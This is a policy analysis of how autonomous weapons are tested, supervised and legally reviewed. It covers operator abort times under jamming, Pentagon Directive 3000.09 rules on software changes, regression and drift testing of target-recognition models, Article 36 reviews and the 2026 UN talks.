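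Partial jamming also reduces the operator's time margin. Suppose the console repeats the stop command once a second and has time for six attempts. All six fail less than 2% of the time if each has a 50% chance of getting through, but about 26% of the time if each has a 20% chance. These figures assume the attempts are independent, but a jammer that blocks one attempt will often block the next.

The Department of Defense does not prescribe any of these behaviours. But a supervised weapon's operators must be able to intervene despite a failure, and the department counts jamming and degraded communications as failures. On a strict reading, a weapon that keeps choosing and attacking targets after losing contact is not operator-supervised, so a service should not use the exemptions for supervised weapons to avoid senior review. This matters more for a robot boat supervised from shore than for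 a ship's gun wired to a console on board.

Developers can build systems that keep working without a communications link. *GURU* describes trials in DARPA's CODE programme in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, at times with communications offline and satellite navigation unavailable. While communications were offline, supervision can only have consisted of the instructions the aircraft already had. The trials are evidence that aircraft can continue a mission when cut off, but not that anyone could have stopped them during that time.

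### Limits set before launch

If nobody can correct a weapon in flight, its commander can still limit in advance where and how long it searches, what types of target it may attack and how many times it may fire. These limits do not depend on a radio link or an operator's reaction time. For example, a munition confined to a stretch of open sea cannot attack a school even if its software misclassifies what it sees, provided its navigation works.

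Time limits also keep the commander's information current. Suppose a commander has checked that an area contains no civilian vehicles, but an average of six an hour drive into it at random times. The chance that none has arrived is about 90% after one minute, 37% after ten minutes and 1 in 400 after an hour. These times are measured from when the commander last saw the area, not from when the munition begins to search. If the munition takes twenty minutes to get there, the chance that the area is still free of civilian vehicles has fallen to about 14% by then.

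Limits on target type, place and time do not account for events that nobody foresaw. The crew of a tank may climb out and surrender, an ambulance may stop beside it, or the two sides may agree a ceasefire. The tank would still fall within all three limits, so the munition would not break off its attack. A limit on target type is also only as reliable as the target-recognition model that applies it.

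Limits on where and how long a weapon may operate replace live supervision best where little can change, such as on the open sea or during a short attack on a remote radar site. They work much less well in a town, where more can change. A commander can tighten the limits to compensate, but eventually the area and time become so small that the weapon can find hardly any targets.

### A nominal veto or real control?

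Critics argue that human approval is often a formality. An article in War on the Rocks contends that as the time between detection and strike shrinks, human review "devolves into checkbox compliance". It cites accounts of rapid approvals in Gaza from +972 Magazine, where one source described spending 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli systems recommended targets to people, so they were not autonomous weapons. But if approval can become a formality when a strike requires a human decision, a veto could become one more easily, because the strike proceeds if the operator does nothing.

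The facts about Gaza are in dispute. Kahn and colleagues write that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender, one of the systems, reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept under their rules of engagement.

That account fits the opposing view, in which people exercise control mainly by planning and authorising attacks, usually with more time and information than someone at a console has. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that AI can take over technical and tactical detail and so shift people towards higher-level choices, including compliance with the law, but it says this would happen "in a perfect world".

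Planning gives commanders real control, because changing the search area changes what the weapon can hit. But that control covers only what the planners considered, and a bad decision at that stage affects every attack that follows. If commanders use their judgment and accept a system that is wrong one time in ten, it will still make mistaken strikes.

Faster planning can weaken this kind of control too. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI tools could reduce work that took hours or days to seconds (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human team that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces fifty in a day. One officer reviewing those fifty in an eight-hour shift would have less than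 ten minutes for each. That is far longer than 20 seconds, but it may not be enough to find out who lives near the target.

A reviewer can rely on both limits on the weapon's use and operator intervention, since they address different problems. Limits are better at preventing errors that planners can foresee, such as attacks outside the intended area. Surrenders, ceasefires and unexpected bystanders require someone who can still intervene, or a commander who has openly accepted the risk that nobody can. Reviewers should count the operator's veto as a safeguard only after checking that it works.

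### What a review could measure

Before fielding a weapon, officials check that trained operators can understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. A console could pass all of these checks and still leave the operator too little time to intervene.

Testers could start by measuring the share of mistaken attacks that operators detect. They can use a simulator, since they are testing the person and the console more than the munition. The mistaken attacks should be rare and come without warning, because operators who expect one in every session will look harder than they would in war. If one attack in a hundred is mistaken, testers need about 2,000 simulated attacks to include 20 mistaken ones. At 30 seconds each, that is about 17 hours at a console, which they should divide among several crews. If the crews catch 19 of the 20, the true detection rate could still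 be as low as 78% (at 95% confidence). Testers should also count how often operators stop valid attacks, since an operator who stops every attack will catch every mistaken one.

The time to abort should be measured from the first visible sign of a mistake until the weapon has broken off, with each step timed separately. Reviewers need to know the share of aborts completed before impact, not just an average time. This share should be measured when the operator is supervising the largest number of weapons they will be assigned, several attacks are happening at once, and the crew has already been on duty for hours.

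Testers should then repeat the aborts under jamming of several strengths and record how many commands get through in time. They should also cut the link completely at different points in the flight, including the last few seconds, and check that the weapon does what its designers intended.

Reviewers can combine the results:

share of wrong attacks stopped = share detected × share of those decided in time × share of those commands that arrive in time

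If the three shares are 80%, 90% and 70%, operators stop about half of the wrong attacks. Supervision would then reduce a weapon's rate of unintended engagements from, for example, one in 1,000 launches to about one in 2,000. This is a useful improvement, but much less than the near-certain protection that the word "supervised" may suggest.

Testers have to measure all three shares under the same conditions. Jamming that blocks the stop command may also freeze the video, so an operator who detects 80% of mistakes on a clear screen may detect far fewer when the link is failing. If testers measure detection in a simulator without jamming and command delivery on a test range with jamming, then multiply the results, they will probably overestimate how many wrong attacks an operator can stop.

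## What happens when the software or the battlefield changes after approval?

Tests cover one version of a weapon's software, in particular conditions and against particular enemy tactics. Senior officials therefore approve a weapon for certain missions, places and targets. The Pentagon's AI principles call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. The Pentagon also requires commanders to use each weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval.

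### When a change needs a new senior review

The 2023 directive requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, intended missions, intended operating environments, intended targets, or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon "so as to fall outside the scope" of what officials approved. The modified weapon must then pass both stages of approval again.

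The directive does not define what counts as a substantial difference, so the wording of the approval matters a great deal. An approval for "armoured vehicles in open country" allows many changes, while one for "one model of tank, in desert, with software version 4.2" allows almost none. Broad wording lets engineers correct faults quickly, but it also covers conditions nobody has tested.

Under the directive, a modified weapon is compared with the approved version, not with the version just before it. Suppose each of twelve monthly updates raises the false-alarm rate by 10 percent. No single update looks substantial, but together they more than triple the rate. A service that compares each version only with the previous one would miss the cumulative increase.

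The test is less clear when the weapon stays the same but its surroundings change. Sending an unaltered weapon to a new kind of terrain arguably counts as a modification, since the intended environment is on the list. But if refugees start driving through the approved area, neither the design nor the intended use has changed, and the wording does not clearly require a new review. The directive relies on monitoring and retesting for such cases.

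### Retesting and operating states

After a weapon's initial operational testing, any change must undergo "appropriate" testing to ensure it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers must use automated tools where feasible and look for new operating states.

An operating state is a variable, or a set of variables, that describes what the system is doing. A state transition matrix shows which states can follow which. A simple one for an attack drone might look like this:

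| From | To search | To track | To attack | To break off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | No | – | Yes |
| Break off | Yes | No | No | – |

Suppose the drone checks that a vehicle is inside the permitted area while tracking it. An update that let the drone go straight from searching to attacking would change one "No" to "Yes" and let it attack without that check. Each new state also adds many possible transitions. Going from four states to five, for example, raises the number from 12 to 20.

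The directive requires separate tests for each new or revised state, and a change to the matrix "may require" a new operational test of the whole system. These rules suit conventional software better than trained models. Retraining a target-recognition model can change which vehicles cause the drone to move from tracking to attacking without changing any entry in the matrix. Only the general rule about testing any further change clearly covers such retraining.

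The Pentagon's operational test director decides how much follow-up testing to require. This year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The cut could leave fewer people to examine each update.

### How regression tests work

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. For conventional software, engineers store a set of inputs with the correct response to each, and the new version has to pass every test. For example, if the input is a position outside the drone's permitted area, the software must refuse to attack.

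No recognition model labels every image correctly, so engineers run the old and new versions on the same labelled images and compare the results class by class. They count the images that each version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two versions were equally good, these disagreements would split about evenly. Before the test, engineers should decide how much worse the new version may perform on each class, with the tightest limits for civilian vehicles and friendly troops.

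A test set with few images of one class can miss a serious fault. If the new version mistakes 3% of farm lorries for tanks, it has a 54% chance of making no mistake on a test set with only 20 lorries. Reusing the same images also weakens the test, because engineers who see the results every week gradually tune the model to those images. Testers therefore need to keep adding new images.

### How drift monitors work

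A drift monitor compares the data a weapon receives in use with the data from its tests. It usually looks for changes in the images or in the model's scores, because it cannot measure errors directly until someone has labelled the new images.

One common measure, the population stability index, sorts the scores into bands and compares the share in each:

index = sum over all bands of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

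Here p is a band's share of scores in testing and q is its share now. Suppose 10% of scores were low in testing, 20% were medium and 70% were high, and this week the shares are 15%, 45% and 40%. The index is 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.17, or 0.39. Lenders, who use the index to check credit models, often treat anything above 0.25 as a large change. That threshold is a rule of thumb, and a weapon's developers would need to set their own.

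The index shows that something has changed, but not whether the weapon is making more mistakes. Harmless autumn light might trigger it, and it might miss a few combine harvesters that the model confidently labels as tanks, because high scores are within the monitor's normal range.

To measure errors, analysts have to find out what each vehicle really was. After an attack they may have only wreckage to examine, and they may never learn about the tanks the weapon passed over. A single-use munition out of radio contact may send back no data. One solution is to run the same model on reconnaissance drones, which can record its decisions without attacking anything.

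Before a weapon is fielded, officials must confirm that monitoring is in place. But the directive does not set a deadline for responding to a warning or require units to stop using the weapon while testers investigate.

### A month of new camouflage

Suppose senior officials have approved a drone to attack one model of tank on open farmland in daylight. The approval lists camouflage nets among the expected countermeasures.

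On day 1, the enemy starts covering its tanks with sheets that block heat. The share of tanks the drone detects falls from 95% to 50%, and the drift monitor issues an alert. The software has not changed, so a regression test has nothing to compare. The service should test the existing version against the sheets, mainly to check that they cause missed tanks but no false alarms. As the directive is worded, the enemy's change does not by itself require a new review.

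On day 4, engineers lower the score a vehicle needs before the drone treats it as a target. This single number affects every decision the drone makes. In regression tests, the drone detects more tanks, but its false-alarm rate triples. The engineers reject the change, so it needs no further testing.

On day 9, they retrain the model with pictures of the covered tanks and run the regression tests again:

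| Test images | Number | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered tanks detected | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |
| Covered tanks detected | 1,000 | 500 | 900 |
| Cars and vans labelled as tanks | 9,000 | 45 | 9 |
| Farm lorries under tarpaulins labelled as tanks | 1,000 | 4 | 30 |
| All images labelled correctly | 12,000 | 95.0% | 98.4% |

The average has improved, and the false-alarm rate across all civilian vehicles has fallen from 0.49% to 0.39%. But the new version mistakes lorries for tanks more than seven times as often as the old one, perhaps because it has learned to associate draped fabric with tanks. This doesn't show up in the averages because the test set has nine cars and vans for every lorry. At harvest time, when half the civilian vehicles might be lorries under tarpaulins, the false-alarm rate would be about 1.55%, compared with 0.45% for the old version. The engineers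 should reject this version too.

By day 16, they have retrained the model again with many more pictures of lorries, and it does no worse on any class of civilian vehicle than the approved version. This version also needs an operational test, with ordinary crews flying the drone over covered tanks and lorries, because stored pictures cannot show how the whole drone performs against the sheets. It probably does not need a new review, since the sheets serve the same purpose as the nets in the approval. It probably would need one if officials had approved the drone because tanks stood out clearly in its thermal images.

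On day 23, the engineers add a function that makes the drone descend for a closer look when its confidence is low. This creates a new operating state and new transitions, so the function needs its own tests, and the whole drone should have another operational test. If the drone must still return to tracking and check its position before attacking, the existing approval can reasonably cover the change. If it can attack directly from the closer look, the service should submit the change for a new review, because the officials approved a design that included the position check.

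On day 30, a commander asks for the drone to attack supply lorries too. If the model already recognises them, the engineers may only have to add one entry to a list. But that entry substantially changes the intended targets, so the drone needs a new review at both stages, or a waiver for urgent military need. The retraining altered millions of weights and probably stayed within the approval, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to the scrutiny it needs.

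### Fast corrections and new faults

The directive requires weapons to be quick to reprogram, but the hypothetical drone's first two corrections would both have made it more dangerous to civilians.

Militaries face pressure to update drones quickly. Accounts of the war in Ukraine often describe both sides changing drones' radios and software within weeks to get around new jamming. These accounts are mostly anecdotal and seldom concern target-recognition models, so they do not show how often such models change. The monthly cycle in the example is an assumption. If an enemy did change its camouflage every four weeks, and each update took three weeks to build and test, the drone would have current software for only one week in four.

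How quickly an update should be released depends on which error it corrects. Waiting for tests reduces military effectiveness but does not endanger bystanders if the old version only misses tanks. Delay is dangerous if the old version has started attacking lorries, although commanders can ground the drone or restrict it to areas without lorries while engineers work. Returning to an earlier, tested version is often safer than rushing out a new one, provided the earlier version does not have the same fault.

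American policy is moving towards faster updates. The mission of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command includes building uncrewed forces that "operationalize adaptation" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). If AI makes updates faster to write, testing will take up a larger share of the wait, and commanders will have more reason to want testing cut. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), President Trump's June memorandum treats speed and safety as processes that can run in parallel rather than in sequence. Regression tests can run alongside development, but an operational test of the finished version has to wait until that version exists.

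A May draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to revise the directive within a year of enactment. The revised directive would have to include procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities following material changes to software, models, data, or operational context" and a timetable for re-evaluating approved weapons, which would help with gradual changes that no single update reveals. The Senate committee's draft would write the existing review into law and add testing criteria and a repository of incidents, according to the Arms Control Association. Negotiators have since agreed on a combined text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. It may differ from both drafts.

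### Models bought from companies

A weapon's maker may buy its recognition model from another company, which could change the model for its own reasons, such as making it run faster. Under the June memorandum, no company may have the ability to "materially modify" military AI without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that could send unapproved updates to a weapon would therefore be a problem even if it never sent one.

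The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the clause, which also covers disabling and degrading a system, as a ban on "kill switches". The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that it expects the memorandum's demands to become contract requirements.

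Engineers can enforce part of the rule by computing a digital fingerprint of the model that testers examined and building the weapon to run only a model file that matches it and carries a government signature. This works for a model stored on a drone. It is harder if CSIS is right that the targeting software behind the drones should count as part of the weapon, because some of that software may run on a company's servers, where the company could replace a model overnight.

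The White House memorandum does not define "material modification" or explain how it relates to the directive's "substantially differ", so a company could treat a retrained model as routine maintenance while a tester treated it as a new algorithm. The memorandum also does not name the official who must approve a change or require that person to see test results. A contracting officer could therefore approve an update because the supplier said average accuracy had improved, even though it had also improved in the version that mistook lorries for tanks. The memorandum ordered standard testing methods within 120 days, by about 3 October, including methods for checking that systems conform to requirements. But it allows for classified methods, so suppliers and outside researchers may not see all of them.

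The clause also does not oblige a company to supply corrections. If a supplier stops supporting an old model and the enemy changes its camouflage, the weapon performs worse even though no one has modified it. The memorandum's main penalty is ending contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though it allows exceptions of up to a year. Ending a contract may leave the military with a model it cannot retrain, unless it already has the weights, the training data and the right to alter them.

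## How do legal reviews and other states treat the same risks?

Few governments have published anything like the Pentagon's senior review. Other governments do share the legal review with the United States, in which lawyers decide whether armed forces could lawfully use a new weapon. The lawyers do not measure error rates, but they can reject a weapon that is too unreliable.

### Article 36

The main treaty rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. When a member state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether using the weapon would "in some or all circumstances" break the protocol or any other international law that binds it. The duty applies to states that buy weapons as well as those that make them, so an importing state cannot rely only on the manufacturer's opinion.

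More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Australia, China and Russia. Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure or require states to publish their findings, and no international body checks that the reviews take place. Researchers have identified only a couple of dozen states with a standing review procedure.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews since 1974, three years before the protocol existed. Other treaties and customary law (rules that bind states through their general practice) also prohibit some weapons, and a military must check what it buys to comply with them. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, reviewers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause needless suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a class that the law specifically bans.

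States disagree about how far the duty to conduct legal reviews extends beyond the protocol's members. Türkiye, which has not joined, told the UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026 that each state should conduct them "in accordance with its own obligations", according to a UN transcript. It added that accepting the draft wording did not mean it recognised a settled rule of customary law. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026), by contrast, wants a binding treaty that would include the draft's requirements on reviews and testing.

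### When unreliability becomes unlawful

The protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks with a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective, such as a rocket too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. They also include attacks with a weapon whose effects its users cannot limit as the law requires, such as a contagious disease, which nobody can stop from spreading to civilians.

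A weapon's accuracy can help determine whether an attack is lawful. In 1995, Croatian Serb forces fired Orkan rockets with cluster warheads at Zagreb from about 50 kilometres away, the limit of the rockets' range, where one could land roughly a kilometre off target. In 2007, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the rockets could not hit specific targets, given their characteristics and the firing distance, and convicted the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić. Firing the same rocket at an isolated airfield from much closer might have been lawful.

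A weapon is not unlawful merely because it sometimes errs. All weapons sometimes miss or malfunction, and no treaty sets a maximum error rate. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires commanders to do "everything feasible" to verify their targets, but does not require them to be infallible. It also prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

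A lawyer's judgment of an autonomous weapon can depend on where a commander sends it. The munition with a 1% false-alarm rate in the earlier example would direct more than half its attacks at civilian vehicles in a crowded area, but very few in an area with little traffic. A lawyer could hardly accept the first use but might accept the second.

It is less clear how the law should treat errors that a commander expects but cannot identify in advance. Suppose testing shows that one attack in fifty will strike a civilian car. The commander could count harm to the people in that car as expected incidental harm and weigh it against the military advantage. But incidental harm usually means harm from an attack aimed at something else, such as the blast from a strike on a nearby tank, and here the weapon has selected the car itself. The classification matters because a large enough military advantage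 can justify incidental harm, but no advantage can justify a failure to distinguish civilians from military targets.

### How predictable must an autonomous weapon be?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes compliance with the laws of war, takes a strict view. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) begins with how autonomous weapons work. Once someone activates the weapon, its sensors compare the surroundings with a general target profile, such as the heat signature of a type of vehicle. The user does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where.

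The law nevertheless requires people to judge whether each attack is lawful. The ICRC concludes that a commander must assess every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, including any reasonably foreseeable changes. Commanders can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. If a weapon's workings are opaque, for example because it keeps learning after activation, its users may have too little control over its effects, which could make it indiscriminate by nature.

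The ICRC wants a treaty to ban weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict or explain. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, whose legal protection can change in seconds if they surrender or are wounded. For other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit targets, area, duration and scale, allow use only where no civilians are present, and require supervision by people able to intervene in time.

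Some military lawyers require less of the weapon itself. Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, argued in 2013 that an autonomous weapon unable to tell civilians from combatants need not be unlawful in itself, because some battlefields have no civilians. A commander could use it against tanks in a remote desert or warships on the high seas. Sending it into a town would be unlawful, but Schmitt places that under the rules on attacks, which apply to the commander.

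Schmitt is right that a weapon can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another, and the ICRC's proposal would allow autonomous weapons where no civilians are present. But his argument makes the legal review less useful as a safeguard. If a weapon passes because it could be lawful in an empty desert, a commander near a town can learn almost nothing from the review about whether it would be lawful to use there.

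The ICRC's standard is also open to objection because it requires users to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law. Read literally, this goes further than the protocol's duty to do everything feasible. Artillery crews cannot guarantee where every shell will land either. The ICRC's best reply is that the commander of an autonomous weapon may have to complete all the checks before launch, so those checks need to cover more possibilities than those of an operator who watches the target and can check it again just before firing.

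The two sides also use "predictable" in different senses. A commander may be unable to predict which tank a munition will hit but still know, from good tests, that it attacks the wrong vehicle once in 1,000 launches over a certain kind of desert. Existing law seems to require this second kind of prediction, because without it nobody can judge whether an attack is discriminate or proportionate. It is much harder to show that the law requires an explanation of each decision. A gunner needs to know how far shells scatter but doesn't need to know the exact cause of every miss. An explanation would still help, because a commander who knows which cues a model relies on may be able to tell when its test results no longer apply.

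The choice of target also affects how much commanders have to predict. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops and stop being one after they get off. A tank seldom becomes a civilian object, although it can change hands or its crew can surrender.

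### Can a lawyer review a model without test data?

A lawyer can tell from design documents whether the warhead is of a banned type, whether the software targets people, and whether the munition has a self-destruct mechanism. For a conventional weapon, drawings and a few test firings may answer most of the remaining questions. But design documents do not show how often a target-recognition model will mistake a farm lorry for a missile launcher. Without test results, a lawyer cannot say whether users can direct the weapon at a specific military objective.

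The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews advises reviewers to consider the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism. Lawyers need testers' help to interpret figures such as "99% accuracy".

A review before development, like the Pentagon's preliminary one, has to rely on forecasts. An early opinion could still be useful if it set conditions, since otherwise it covers only what the developer hopes to build. For example, a lawyer might approve a munition's design on the condition that the munition shows a false-alarm rate below 1 in 1,000 in open desert before anyone fields it.

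The review should also cover the intended conditions of use. The states that negotiated Article 36 recorded that reviewers should analyse a weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every possible misuse. Reviewers therefore do not have to consider whether an officer might deliberately use an anti-tank munition to attack a school. But if the army plans to use the munition near towns, the review should consider traffic, because it is one of the normal conditions of use.

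Lawyers disagree about which rules the review should apply. Some say reviewers should check only whether the weapon is inherently unlawful, and commanders should apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions during each operation. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer who wrote a standard book on weapons law, has argued that a review of an autonomous weapon must also consider those targeting rules. His view is more convincing for a weapon that selects targets out of radio contact, because its software does work that a soldier would otherwise do and nobody can correct the result during the attack.

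### How other states organise their reviews

The British Ministry of Defence's main rules on military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024. They apply five principles from 2022, one of which requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Each main part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI. Project teams assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and more serious risks need approval at a higher level. Separately, military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre conduct the Article 36 review.

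The British rules in JSP 936 apply to AI in general, so they cover software that only recommends targets to a person. The Pentagon's senior review depends mainly on whether the weapon selects targets by itself. An autonomous weapon that follows simple fixed rules and uses no AI might fall outside JSP 936, but it would still need the legal review.

Australia described its "system of control" in a 2019 paper for the UN talks. It said that control builds up through successive stages, including design, testing, legal review, training, rules of engagement, the planning of each attack and an assessment afterwards. But listing these stages does not show that together they provide enough control. If testers use unrepresentative images, the lawyers, trainers and planners who rely on the test results will all be working from flawed evidence.

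Sweden has reviewed weapons since 1974 through a government-appointed delegation whose members include experts in law, medicine and weapons technology as well as the military. If the delegation objects to a weapon, it can urge the responsible agency to change the design, consider an alternative or restrict how forces use it. The mixed membership suits AI reviews well because the engineers can question test results that a lawyer might accept.

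China and Russia have published much less about their procedures, although Article 36 binds both. China's 2018 position paper listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it can learn to exceed human expectations. In 2022, China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" lethal autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. A weapon that can be switched off would not meet the 2018 description, so a ban limited to weapons that do would affect few that militaries would want to buy.

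Russia accepts that human control is important but wants to leave its "specific forms and methods" to each state. Russia's delegate said at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that there was no convincing argument for new restrictions, and argued that autonomous weapons have major advantages under humanitarian law. In earlier papers, Russia listed ways to control such weapons, including greater reliability, realistic testing, deactivation, and limits on targets, time and area. These measures closely resemble what supporters of a treaty want, but Russia treats them as options that each government may apply as it sees fit.

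| State | Who approves | What evidence | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers conduct the legal review; AI projects with serious ethical risks need higher approval | Assessments of ethical risk; evidence that the AI is reliable, robust and secure | JSP 936 and a description of legal reviews, but not the reviews themselves |
| Australia | Defence lawyers conduct the legal review; commanders control use | Test results, technical information and intended use | Papers for the UN talks, but not individual reviews |
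| Sweden | A government-appointed delegation conducts the legal review | The agency's account of the weapon, examined by legal, military, medical and technical experts | The ordinance that governs reviews; decisions are largely secret |
| China | Little disclosed | Little disclosed | Position papers and statements |
| Russia | Little disclosed | A general list of controls, including realistic testing | Papers and statements |

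None of these states has published a maximum acceptable rate of unintended engagements. The British, Australian and Swedish documents show that procedures exist, but not how often reviewers reject an autonomous weapon or restrict its use.

### The UN talks

The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) set up a group of experts on autonomous weapons in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Much of the discussion concerns a two-tier approach. According to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, the first tier would prohibit some weapons and the second would place limits and requirements on all others, but states still disagree about which weapons belong in each.

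The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. It agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons that differs from the Pentagon's. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded that the description depends on what a system "is capable of", not what it was designed for. A drone able to select and attack targets by itself would therefore count as a lethal autonomous weapon even if its users approved every strike. Under the American definition, the same drone might be semi-autonomous because of how its users intend to operate it.

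The two definitions agree on groups of targets. The chair said a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the system decides which objects in that class to attack, the system is still an autonomous weapon. He did not address what happens if the formation scatters.

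An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains provisions the group was considering on testing, limits and human control. Several of them changed before the report was adopted.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Changes by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | States should review new weapons, and review them again after changes with a significant impact on target selection or effects | Reviews remained; Türkiye interprets them as limited to each state's own obligations |
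| Testing | States should test and evaluate weapons, including through realistic simulations | The July draft added predictability and reliability; the final text omits both words |
| Limits | States should limit target types, duration, area and number of engagements, and restrict use to "military objects" | The ICRC's proposed restriction to objects military by nature was missing from the July draft |
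| Human control | States should ensure a responsible chain of command, timely deactivation or self-destruction, and human approval of significant changes to the mission | Human control and judgment remained; the reference to ethical considerations was cut |
| Manufacture and transfer | States must refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, with narrow exceptions | The chair deleted this paragraph on 3 September |

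Much of the December draft would be familiar to an American reviewer, including its measures to reduce "the risk of unintended engagements", such as understandable controls and training in the weapon's limitations. But the draft does not require approval by senior officials or set an acceptable level of risk. Most of its testing and control measures are things that states "should" do.

The words "predictability" and "reliability" disappeared from the draft very late. According to the ICRC, the July version required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". Armenia was still welcoming the draft's safeguards on reliability on 3 September, according to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's session. The chair acknowledged that some delegations objected to terms that humanitarian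 law did not define and that states interpreted differently. He appears to have been referring to the passage on predictability and reliability, which he had tried to save by adding explanations.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed both words, along with explainability, traceability, and references to design and development. The organization blames Russia, the United States, and others for weakening the text, but does not identify which state objected to which word. Austria's delegate also complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute".

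The loss matters, though less than it may seem. The July draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if users could not anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. That paragraph was apparently still in the text on the last day, when Türkiye listed it among the paragraphs it understood to reflect existing obligations. The chair also reported that the agreed measures require people to be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances. Nobody could do that for a target-recognition model without testing its reliability. But a developer could now argue that a general description of the weapon was enough, whereas the earlier wording would have directed attention to how consistently the weapon works.

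Both sides also cared about the details of human control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to retain a list that included operational limits, a ban on machines changing their own targets or mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the rule on mission parameters still allows autonomous functions within parameters a person has already authorised. It also denied that the text requires constant, direct control. On that reading, a munition could select among targets for an hour without radio contact if a commander had set its limits.

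The chair also considered words such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous and replaced them with "material". The Pentagon's rule on modified weapons is ambiguous in the same way, but "material" is hardly more precise unless someone specifies which changes count.

### What the review conference decided

The experts' report is not binding. It recommended that the CCW's review conference in November endorse the agreed elements and decide how to continue. By then, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty. Seventy of these belonged to the convention, a majority of its 128 parties, according to Human Rights Watch. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

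The conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed treaty negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively.

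The wording grew weaker during the last night. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a text circulated at about two in the morning would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold, who works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, also blames the United States, but the objections he describes from the final hours came from Russia.

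Legal reviewers therefore have no new international standard for testing or predictability, and they may still lack one in 2028 because the eventual instrument need not be binding. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate stricter rules outside the convention, without Russian or American consent. States did this in 1997 to ban anti-personnel landmines, after talks within the convention had produced only restrictions. The new rules would bind only the states that joined.

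## Has the review been applied, and what escapes it?

For more than six years after the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, no weapon had to go through the directive's senior review. A spokesperson confirmed this in March 2019, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. Perhaps no service was building a weapon that needed the review, or services may have avoided it by leaving the choice of targets to an operator or by generously classifying their weapons as exempt.

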